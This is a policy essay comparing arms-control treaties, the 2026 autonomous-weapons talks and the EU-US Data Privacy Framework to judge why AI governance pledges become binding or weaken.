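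The Soviet Union went on to build a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no foreign inspector had the right to investigate. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to draft an inspection protocol. In spring 2001 its chairman circulated a full text that provided for declarations by laboratories and factories, visits to check those declarations, and investigations of suspected breaches. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American biodefence work and biotechnology companies. Negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

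The American objection had some merit. The equipment that grows a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a country that was cheating might sterilise it before inspectors arrived. But the United States had no comparable system to offer.

The 1972 biological convention committed its members to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons "with a view to reaching early agreement". The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, 25 years after that promise. It created a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, which visits military sites and private chemical plants. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, eleven years after the final deadline.

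The word "declared" matters because, after Syria joined in 2013, the inspectorate's investigators concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. Even so, the inspectorate could publicly name Syria, whereas the outside world waited 13 years for an admission about Sverdlovsk.

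### When the words stay the same

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based in space. It defined missile defences as systems "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. For 13 years American officials took the ban to cover any technology. In October 1985, while Reagan was pursuing defences that might use lasers, his national security adviser said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles.

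The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, based the argument on the word "currently" in the treaty's definition. If the word limited the ban to 1972 technology, the ban did not cover lasers. An agreed statement attached to the treaty dealt with future technologies, but he read it as restricting only their deployment. Under this "broad" interpretation, the United States could have tested a laser weapon in orbit without amending the treaty. Critics replied that "currently" only described the components of the day, and that under Sofaer's reading the ban on space weapons would cover almost none that anyone was likely to build.

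The administration partly backed down within days, saying it would follow the narrow reading in practice but that the broad one was legally justified. Congress refused to fund tests that only the broad reading allowed, and President Clinton formally returned to the narrow one in 1993. Because of this episode, when the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret the text as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time.

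Reinterpretation can start even before a final text exists. On 2 April 2015 Iran and six world powers announced the outline of a deal on Iran's nuclear programme. They issued a brief joint statement, and the American government published its own fact sheet, under which sanctions relief would follow once inspectors had confirmed Iran's main steps. A week later Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, insisted that all sanctions end on the day of the deal.

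The full text of the Iran deal, published on 14 July 2015, largely matched the American account of when sanctions would be lifted. The main relief came in January 2016, after inspectors reported that Iran had complied. On inspections, the Americans got somewhat less than their fact sheet implied. It described access to suspicious sites "anywhere in the country", while the July text allowed a dispute over a site to run for up to 24 days before Iran had to open it. No such text exists to settle the different accounts that Washington and Beijing gave of their AI understandings in 2026. The Iran deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, which made it easy for Trump to leave in 2018.

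### Dates and lags

| Agreement | Public promise | Text signed or agreed | In force | Lag in months | What changed on the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM Treaty | May 1971 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 16 | Little; the US reinterpreted it in 1985 |
| INF Treaty | October 1986 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 20 | Ceiling of 100 warheads became a total ban |
| Biological Weapons Convention | November 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 64 | Ban on use and UN investigations dropped |
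| START I | October 1986 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 98 | Main ceilings kept |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | July 1974 | December 1990 | 197 | Same limit, stronger verification |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1972 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 301 | Bare promise to negotiate became a ban with inspectors |
| SALT II | November 1974 | June 1979 | Never | None | Ceiling lowered, Backfire left out |
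| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | May 1995 | September 1996 | Not yet | None | Needs 44 named ratifications |
| Biological inspection protocol | September 1994 | Never | Never | None | Abandoned |
| Iran nuclear deal | April 2015 | July 2015 | Not a treaty; took effect January 2016 | None | Conflicting accounts settled by the text |

An average of these lags would mean very little because the cases are not a random sample. Historians write about promises that ended in success or scandal and forget many that lapsed. In June 1990, for instance, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an accord to stop making chemical weapons and cut their stockpiles to 5,000 tons each. It never entered into force, and few people outside the field remember it. The starting dates also depend partly on hindsight. Reykjavik looks like the beginning of the INF Treaty because a treaty followed, but newspapers at the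 time mostly reported the summit as a failure.

The table also leaves out promises that never needed a treaty. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Gorbachev answered with similar measures eight days later. The American withdrawal was complete by the following summer. But neither side had a right to inspect the other's cuts.

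### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block any decision. The December 2021 review conference ended without binding controls on autonomous weapons, according to *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022).

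In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to work out "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations (2025)). The group was to finish preferably before the end of 2025, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It finished on 5 September 2026.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others succeeded in removing from the experts' final report: references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The report also now covers only international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law. Because humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, the text would not cover a police force that sent an autonomous armed drone to a protest. The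 report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment.

The review conference met in Geneva in the week of 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed the idea early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his tone is partisan, but his account of the sequence of changes is specific.

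| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
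| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

Russia objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and delegates heard that its head of delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms. That Friday, while American diplomats in Geneva resisted a binding rule, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions.

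The experts now have until 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said one could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

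The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, since the experts may now write an instrument and not just its elements, but it's clearly weaker than what most members wanted. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the number hardly matters under consensus. If the experts keep to their schedule, the talks will have lasted 14 years before anyone decides whether the result will be law.

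Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines. After this same convention adopted only partial limits on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. They did, and the ban entered into force in March 1999, 29 months after the invitation, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Burkhalter (2026), in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, notes that several countries have since withdrawn from the ban. They include Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which fear Russia's army. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* suggests also building support in the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, and in regional groups in Latin America and Africa.

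### How far the comparison with AI goes

Rivalry is the most obvious similarity between AI and these cases. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, because a country that limits its own forces may hand an advantage to one that does not (quoted in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*). American policy gives other governments reason to worry. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy commits the United States to dominating autonomous weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev were also rivals, but they could give up a whole class of missile because each could check that the other had done the same.

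An inspector who tests how well a model can hack may also learn techniques that its owner wants to hide, much as a visitor to an American biodefence laboratory might have. The INF inspections dealt with this problem by limiting where inspectors could go and what they could examine, so they learned little about anything except the banned missiles. An AI agreement could try something similar, for example by letting inspectors run agreed tests on a model without taking away its weights or the detailed results.

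An agreement could police the training of new AI models much more easily than the possession of old ones. Training a leading model takes a very large data centre, with a power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see. An inspector could in principle watch such a site as the Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk. But an SS-20 was 16 metres long and left the factory by rail, while the weights of a finished model fit on a few disks or can be sent over a cable. Soviet crews could also burn a missile in front of American witnesses, but someone who watches a file being deleted cannot know that it was the last copy.

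Biological weapons are the better precedent in that respect, because a laboratory can regrow them from a single vial. The precedent is discouraging, since members of the biological weapons treaty never agreed on inspections. AI is also harder to measure than a nuclear test. The two superpowers took almost 16 years to agree on how to measure the yield of a nuclear test, even though yield is a physical quantity. A model's score on a test of dangerous skills depends on who runs the test, how long they try and what tools they give the model.

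Private ownership also matters, though less than people often suppose. Companies own the leading AI models, whereas governments owned the missiles, and Project Ploughshares argues that soldiers, coders and private companies are setting the pace on the battlefield. The chemical convention covered private companies by requiring every member to pass national laws. American chemical manufacturers supported it, but they had little to lose because they did not sell nerve gas. A treaty that limited frontier models would restrict the main product of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are likely to fight harder over the details.

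The biggest difference may be that AI changes faster than missiles did. The SS-20 had been in service for about a decade when the INF Treaty banned it, so a 20-month lag did not make the text obsolete. Leading AI companies release new models every few months. An AI treaty completed as quickly as the INF Treaty would still take effect several model generations after the promise, and a definition tied to today's systems could become as doubtful as the phrase "currently consisting of" did for missile defence.

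## What does the transatlantic data-transfer deal show about agreements in principle?

The United States and the European Commission took 472 days to turn an agreement in principle on personal data into law, about as long as the ABM Treaty took. The resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework has been in force since July 2023. But the promise that American surveillance would be "necessary and proportionate" now depends on what those words mean in American law, and the court that was promised is a review panel inside the US Justice Department. Europe's top court had already struck down two earlier deals, so the negotiators knew judges would examine this one closely.

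### Why the data needs permission

As a general rule, EU law lets companies send personal data to another country only if the data stays adequately protected there. The Commission can approve a whole country through an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country's laws and international commitments protect data well enough. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. Otherwise they mostly rely on standard contractual clauses, ready-made terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data to European standards.

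An American company can't promise what its government will do. If a student in Vienna uploads photos to Facebook, the company's Irish subsidiary passes them to servers in the United States, where the law can oblige Facebook to give data to the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents that showed how much data the agency collected. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, then complained to the Irish data protection authority, and his complaint led to two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

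### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The Commission approved Safe Harbor in July 2000. American companies could voluntarily sign up to a set of privacy principles, and those that did could receive European data. The court struck the decision down on 6 October 2015, for reasons set out in the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-362/14* (2015):

- The Commission had examined only the scheme. It should have asked whether American law gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.
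- The principles bound companies but not the government, and companies had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security.
- General access to the content of people's communications compromised the essence of the right to privacy.
- Europeans had no legal way to see, correct or erase the data that American agencies held on them.

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in July 2016. It added American assurances about the limits on surveillance and an Ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The court struck it down on 16 July 2020. According to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-311/18* (2020), the surveillance programmes were still not limited to what was "strictly necessary", Europeans could not enforce the limits in court, and the Ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence services.

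The judges left standard contractual clauses valid, but a company using them now had to check whether the recipient's country really protected the data, and stop sending it if not. So the ruling also cast doubt on transfers that had never depended on Privacy Shield.

### From Brussels to the statute book

President Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the third deal in Brussels on 25 March 2022, before there was any legal text. The White House's *Joint Statement by the United States and the European Commission* (2022) said that the two sides had "agreed in principle" and that their teams would now translate the arrangement into legal documents. The United States would put its commitments in an executive order, which the Commission would then assess. Until those steps were complete, companies' legal position remained the same.

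Biden signed the order on 7 October 2022, 196 days after the announcement, and the Justice Department issued the rule creating the review court the same day. The Commission published a draft adequacy decision that December and adopted the final one on 10 July 2023.

The order gave agencies a year to update their procedures. Europeans could use the new complaints system only once the attorney general's designation of the EU took effect, along with the adequacy decision, so the lag was 472 days, or about 15 months. An intelligence agency that breaks the rules may have to delete the data or stop collecting it, but it doesn't pay a fine. Companies that break their promises under the framework can face an FTC case for deception.

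### Necessary under whose law?

The wording on surveillance already varied on the day of the announcement. The European Commission's *Trans-Atlantic Data Privacy Framework* (2022) and the White House's *United States and European Commission Announce Trans-Atlantic Data Privacy Framework* (2022) are fact sheets on the same deal. The American one repeats the phrase "necessary and proportionate" near the top but uses different wording in the details.

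| Text | Limit on surveillance |
| --- | --- |
| Joint statement, March 2022 | "necessary and proportionate in the pursuit of defined national security objectives" |
| Commission fact sheet, March 2022 | Access only to "what is necessary and proportionate to protect national security" |
| White House fact sheet, March 2022 | Collection "only where necessary"; it "must not disproportionately impact" privacy |
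| Executive order, October 2022 | "necessary to advance a validated intelligence priority" and "proportionate" to that priority |
| Justice Department rule, October 2022 | The review court reads the order's terms only in light of American law |

In EU law, a measure that intrudes on privacy is not strictly necessary if a less intrusive one would do the job. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), surveillance can be necessary even though it "does not have to be the sole means available". If an agency can already follow an arms dealer's shipments through port records, a European court would probably ask why it also needs the dealer's emails. The order allows the agency to collect them to confirm the same facts. It does require agencies to consider less intrusive sources, and to prefer them where they are "available, feasible, and appropriate", but this test is still looser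 than the European one.

Something similar happened to "proportionate". The order makes proportionality a principle, then provides that a list of detailed safeguards will "fulfill" it. Those safeguards require collection to be "as tailored as feasible" and not to affect privacy disproportionately. An agency that meets this arguably softer wording therefore also meets the principle.

The US Department of Justice's *Data Protection Review Court* (2022) shows the reinterpretation most clearly. It requires the court to interpret the order "exclusively in light of United States law and the United States legal tradition", so the court can't be guided by the European case law on necessity that brought down Privacy Shield when it decides whether an American agency broke the rules.

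Other clauses give the agencies further discretion. The order lists twelve legitimate objectives for surveillance and six for bulk collection (gathering data without selecting particular targets). The president can add to either list, and can keep the addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security. Agencies can also issue classified guidance on which activities the order covers, and the court must treat that guidance as binding. The joint statement had promised "defined" objectives but had not promised that the definition would be public.

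The United States was unlikely to let European judges define the limits of its intelligence work. The legal test for adequacy also allows for differences, since American protection must be equivalent in substance but need not be identical. But a European who read only the Commission's fact sheet would reasonably have assumed that the familiar words had their usual meaning.

### A court inside the Justice Department

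A complaint from that student in Vienna would go through these stages:

1. She complains to the Austrian data protection authority, which checks the complaint and forwards it. She doesn't have to show that anyone spied on her.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official under the director of national intelligence, investigates and can order a remedy.
3. She receives a standard reply, that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. It doesn't reveal which.
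4. She has 60 days to apply to the Data Protection Review Court. Three judges consider the file in secret, and a special advocate argues for her interests. The advocate isn't her lawyer and can't tell her what is in the file.
5. The judges' decision binds the intelligence agencies. She gets the same standard reply as before, with the court's name in it.

A complainant whose emails the NSA had read unlawfully would get the same letter as someone whose emails nobody had read. An agency has good reasons not to tell a suspected spy that it is watching, but the secrecy also means the public can't judge from the replies whether the system works.

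The court is an improvement on the Ombudsperson, who could not bind the agencies. The attorney general must appoint its judges from outside the government, can't supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. But the court is part of the Justice Department and exercises powers that the attorney general delegates to it. The removal rules restrain the attorney general but don't mention the president.

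The American side had reasons for this design. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that ordinary federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which is very hard for someone who doesn't know whether an agency spied on them. A court created by Congress would almost certainly have faced a constitutional challenge over its judges' job protection.

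### What Europe's reviewers said

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gave a non-binding opinion on the draft decision on 28 February 2023. It welcomed "substantial improvements", including the necessity and proportionality requirements and the complaints system, but had concerns about temporary bulk collection and about how complaints would work in practice. It also wanted the Commission to wait until every American intelligence agency had updated its procedures.

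The European Parliament was much harsher. On 11 May 2023 it voted by 306 to 27, with 231 abstentions, for a resolution, also non-binding, urging the Commission not to adopt the decision until it had dealt with the problems. Members objected that necessity and proportionality would be interpreted under US law, that the review court's decisions would be secret, and that a president could dismiss its judges or change the order at any time.

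The Commission did wait for the agencies. The US commerce secretary announced on 3 July that the United States had met its commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Entry into force of adequacy decision for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework*, and the Commission adopted the decision a week later. It left the American interpretation of the key words unchanged. The European Commission (2023) said the new safeguards addressed "all the concerns" the court had raised. The EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, said the two sides had found solutions "both lawful and workable in their respective systems", in a statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2023). That is a fair description of the compromise, but Parliament had objected to each side working within its own system.

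### A watchdog without a quorum

Executive Order 14086 relies partly on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent American agency that examines intelligence programmes. The attorney general consults the board when choosing judges, and the order encourages it to review the complaints system every year.

In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed the board's Democratic members asking them to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and the president removed them without giving a cause, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*. The chair was already due to leave. The Record reported that with a single Republican member left, the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

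The two men sued. The law that created the board doesn't expressly stop a president from firing its members, but a judge ruled in May 2025 that letting a president fire them at will conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan expert body (Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, put that ruling on hold, reasoning that shielding the president's appointees from his oversight would harm the public interest.

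The board continued some of its work. In September 2025 it published its *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), on how the agencies had carried out the order. But this was a staff report with a statement from the one remaining member, which falls short of an independent, bipartisan review.

### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament acting as a private citizen, challenged the adequacy decision soon after the Commission adopted it. On 3 September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed his case. The judges found that the rules on appointing the review court's judges and running the court were enough to guarantee its independence. They also held that bulk collection does not need advance approval from an independent authority, as long as judges can review it afterwards, according to Agence Europe's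 *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*.

The General Court assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not consider the removals of January 2025. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the CJEU had earlier looked at the situation at the time of the legal challenge. The choice of date matters greatly because the deal is based on an executive order, and the main danger is that a later president will change it. The General Court answered that the Commission can amend or repeal its decision if American protections weaken. But the Commission negotiated the deal, and its officials say they will keep defending it.

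Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists his four grounds, which include challenges to the review court's independence and to the president's power to add secretly to the objectives of bulk collection. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the appeal was still pending in November 2026.

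### Does the review court survive Trump v. Slaughter?

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that presidents can dismiss FTC members without cause. The adequacy decision had specifically mentioned that they could not. Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, wrote to the Commission as the EDPB's chair to ask whether the ruling affected the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision. It also argued that the review court's independence rests only on an order that Trump can change at "any moment".

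Christakis and his colleagues take a different view of the review court. They argue that the Supreme Court stopped Congress from limiting the president's power to dismiss officials, but that the executive can still limit itself by regulation, and American courts will hold it to that regulation while it is in force. They add that the Supreme Court did not decide whether its ruling covers officials who act as judges. On this view, the executive order has held up better than a statute would have, at least against this kind of attack.

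Their reading of the ruling is persuasive, but they concede much of noyb's point by writing "while the regulation is in force." They also argue that the government could repeal the rule only through a public and reasoned procedure like the one it used to adopt it, but the Justice Department adopted the rule without asking for public comment, using an exemption for foreign affairs, and could presumably try to repeal it the same way. The president can also revoke the underlying order with a signature.

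American and European officials told a conference in November 2026 that the framework was safe. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, but described the situation as one of "ongoing assessment". Duball reports that Schrems is drafting a third challenge. If the framework fell only because of the FTC, companies could still send data under standard contractual clauses, but those transfers would also be at risk if the CJEU found the surveillance safeguards inadequate.

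### What carries over to AI

Unlike Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked at once, the surveillance order has stayed in place for more than 22 months of his presidency, and the review court's current rules of procedure date from May 2025. The most likely explanation is that the US gets a benefit in return for the surveillance order. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the framework, and they would probably lose their easiest route for European data if the order were revoked. When Trump revoked the AI order, no foreign partner could withdraw a benefit in response. An AI deal that rests on an executive order would probably last longer if the other side's concession, such as easier access to its market, ended with the order.

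The administration left the oversight board without a quorum through three emails and two dismissals. It didn't need to abolish the board or amend the order, and the adequacy decision stayed in force. If an AI agreement relied on a national testing institute, the text could therefore specify how many qualified staff the institute must have and which obligations lapse if it falls below that number. The text could also name the law that governs its key terms. The data deal at least put that choice in writing, so critics could find it and object, which nobody can do with the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI.

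The comparison between the data-transfer deal and AI pledges is weakest on enforcement. EU law gave the court a fixed standard, "essentially equivalent" protection, and let one Facebook user bring the question before it. Most AI pledges have neither. A citizen who thinks the White House accord is too weak has no decision to challenge in court. The EU's AI Act comes closer, since companies can contest the Commission's enforcement decisions in the EU's courts.

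The CJEU's power was also limited. It could cancel the Commission's decision but could not order the NSA to do anything, and its rulings influenced the US government only because American companies wanted the data. The court was slow, too, and companies sent data under the two decisions for a total of about 19 years before it found them invalid.

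## Why do some pledges become binding and others weaken?

How quickly a pledge becomes law seems to depend mostly on whether the person who made it already had the power to carry it out. How much of its content survives depends more on who would gain from breaking it and whether anyone could catch them. Six competing explanations for weak or broken pledges each fit some cases well and others badly.

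### Vague words as the price of agreement

Suppose thirty governments meet for two days. They disagree about what AI companies should have to do, but all of them want something to announce by the end. If vague wording lets each government keep its own view, they will choose it. On this account, the pledge was weak from the start rather than weakened later.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains why states might reasonably prefer soft agreements to hard law. The article is theoretical and uses existing agreements as illustrations. Hard law (precise, binding, and interpreted by a third party) makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts states' freedom more. Softer agreements are easier to reach, leave room for adjustment when nobody knows how a problem will develop, and suit states whose interests differ. They sometimes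 lead to harder agreements as the parties learn more about the problem and each other, but Abbott and Snidal think a soft agreement can also be the better choice in its own right.

The explanation fits New Delhi, where 90 countries endorsed a declaration that obliged none of them to do anything. At Vladivostok in 1974, ambiguity only postponed the dispute, and turning the agreement into a treaty took more than four years. But having few parties doesn't guarantee precision, since the United States and China didn't specify what would trigger the use of their incident channel. Vagueness also can't explain why precise texts weaken. SB 1047 specified its duties in detail, and Newsom vetoed it.

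### A promise that someone else has to keep

A president can announce a rule alone, but usually needs an act of the legislature, an agency procedure or a ratification vote to make it binding. The people who control those steps did not make the promise, and they can refuse, ask for changes or delay.

Biden's reporting duty is the best evidence for this explanation. The part that rested on a power Congress had already granted took effect in about three months, while the permanent rule was never finalized. Similarly, Carter signed SALT II but could not get it through the Senate.

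A lack of legal power can explain why a willing government is slow to regulate AI, but it doesn't explain Britain's inaction. A government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any bill it wants, yet Labour softened its promise of binding AI regulation 34 days after publishing it and still has no bill.

### Lobbying over the small print

Officials write the details of a rule months after the announcement that drew public attention. A company may have millions at stake in a single clause, so it pays people to follow every draft. It also usually knows the technology better than the officials do. The text therefore drifts towards what the company wants.

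Companies spend heavily on lobbying over AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied the US federal government on AI at least once in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 168% more than three years earlier. The count includes work on data centres and self-driving cars, so it overstates the lobbying over safety rules. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In Brussels, the digital industry's lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to a study by two campaign groups cited in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025).

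Lobbying spending doesn't show whether a company sought stronger or weaker rules. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects that included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It also supported the Illinois audit law.

Evidence that lobbying changed particular rules is thinner. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information.

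Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone don't seem to be a means of capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. But they counted citations rather than measuring influence, and comments are just the most visible way to influence a regulator. A company that can get a meeting at the White House has little need to cite sources in a comment. In the study, trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

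*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) took a broader approach, coding 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying to companies complaining that rules treat them unfairly. It found 249 instances. The coding involved a lot of judgment. Two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, then discussed the rest until they agreed. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles, which they sampled from the months around the first three AI summits. Either there was little lobbying to report or reporters rarely saw it. The researchers say the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

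The most direct evidence comes from the drafting of the EU's code of practice. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, drew on interviews and lobby papers to report that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the process (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

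These writers are all critics of the industry, but members of the European Parliament described much the same thing when they complained about who had seen the final draft. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, though. Discrimination was dropped from the list of mandatory risks, but outside evaluation survived in a weaker form.

In January 2026 the two campaign groups published *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights*, which traces the companies' positions article by article in the Digital Omnibus. A match between a lobby paper and a law doesn't show that the lobbying caused the outcome, and in this case the missing standards were a sufficient reason for some delay.

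Secrecy also explains only some of the weakening. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement during months of negotiation out of public view. But Newsom published his reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and anyone could read what Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

### New governments

Elections can end a pledge before it becomes law. Turning an executive order into something more durable often takes longer than the time left in a president's term, as it did with Biden's reporting duty.

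However, pledges can weaken without a change of government, and they can survive one. The same British party made and softened its AI promise, and the same governor signed the RAISE Act and then its replacement. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI but has kept the one on surveillance.

### Rivals who might not stop

A company or country may want everyone to slow down but fear being the only one that does. Each would do best if the others slowed down while it carried on, so if nobody punishes cheating, each expects the others to cheat and stops holding back. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its commitment to pause training.

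In the 1990s, many scholars of treaties inferred that enforcement matters little, because states mostly keep their agreements although hardly anyone punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, that a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and makes no more mistakes than before may simply be playing easier music. Similarly, states may comply because they chose treaties that require little change. Interpreting a compliance rate therefore requires knowing the treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

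In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each would gain in the short run by cheating on an agreement to cut them. Two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of no more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen, so deeper agreements need stronger penalties.

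Downs and colleagues then looked at real agreements. SALT II set ceilings but would still have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50% to 70%. In trade, where agreements became deeper, governments made retaliation against violators close to automatic. Oil tanker rules are a cleaner comparison. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect.

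The INF Treaty is a problem for their argument that deep agreements need formal penalties, because it was deep and had none. They discount it because the Soviet system was disappearing, but Reagan and Gorbachev signed it four years before the Soviet Union broke up. It seems more likely that the treaty held because each side could watch the other destroy its missiles and could rebuild its own if the other stopped.

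For AI, this argument implies that a kept promise may show little about whether the promise changed a company's behavior. A company that publishes a framework it would have written anyway has fully complied with a shallow commitment. The promise to pause training was deep but carried no penalty, and it disappeared when it was about to become burdensome. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new models goes against the theory, since no law obliges its rivals to follow, but the decision is only days old.

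### Promises that nobody can check

A company loses nothing by breaking a pledge if outsiders can't see the breach, and it avoids costs that fall on competitors that keep the pledge. The ban on chemical weapons has inspectors and has fared better than the ban on biological weapons, which has none.

The chemical industry's own safety programme is a closer match for AI companies. American manufacturers set up Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The trade association's members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices, but a board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members set their own targets and graded themselves, no outsider checked the grades, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

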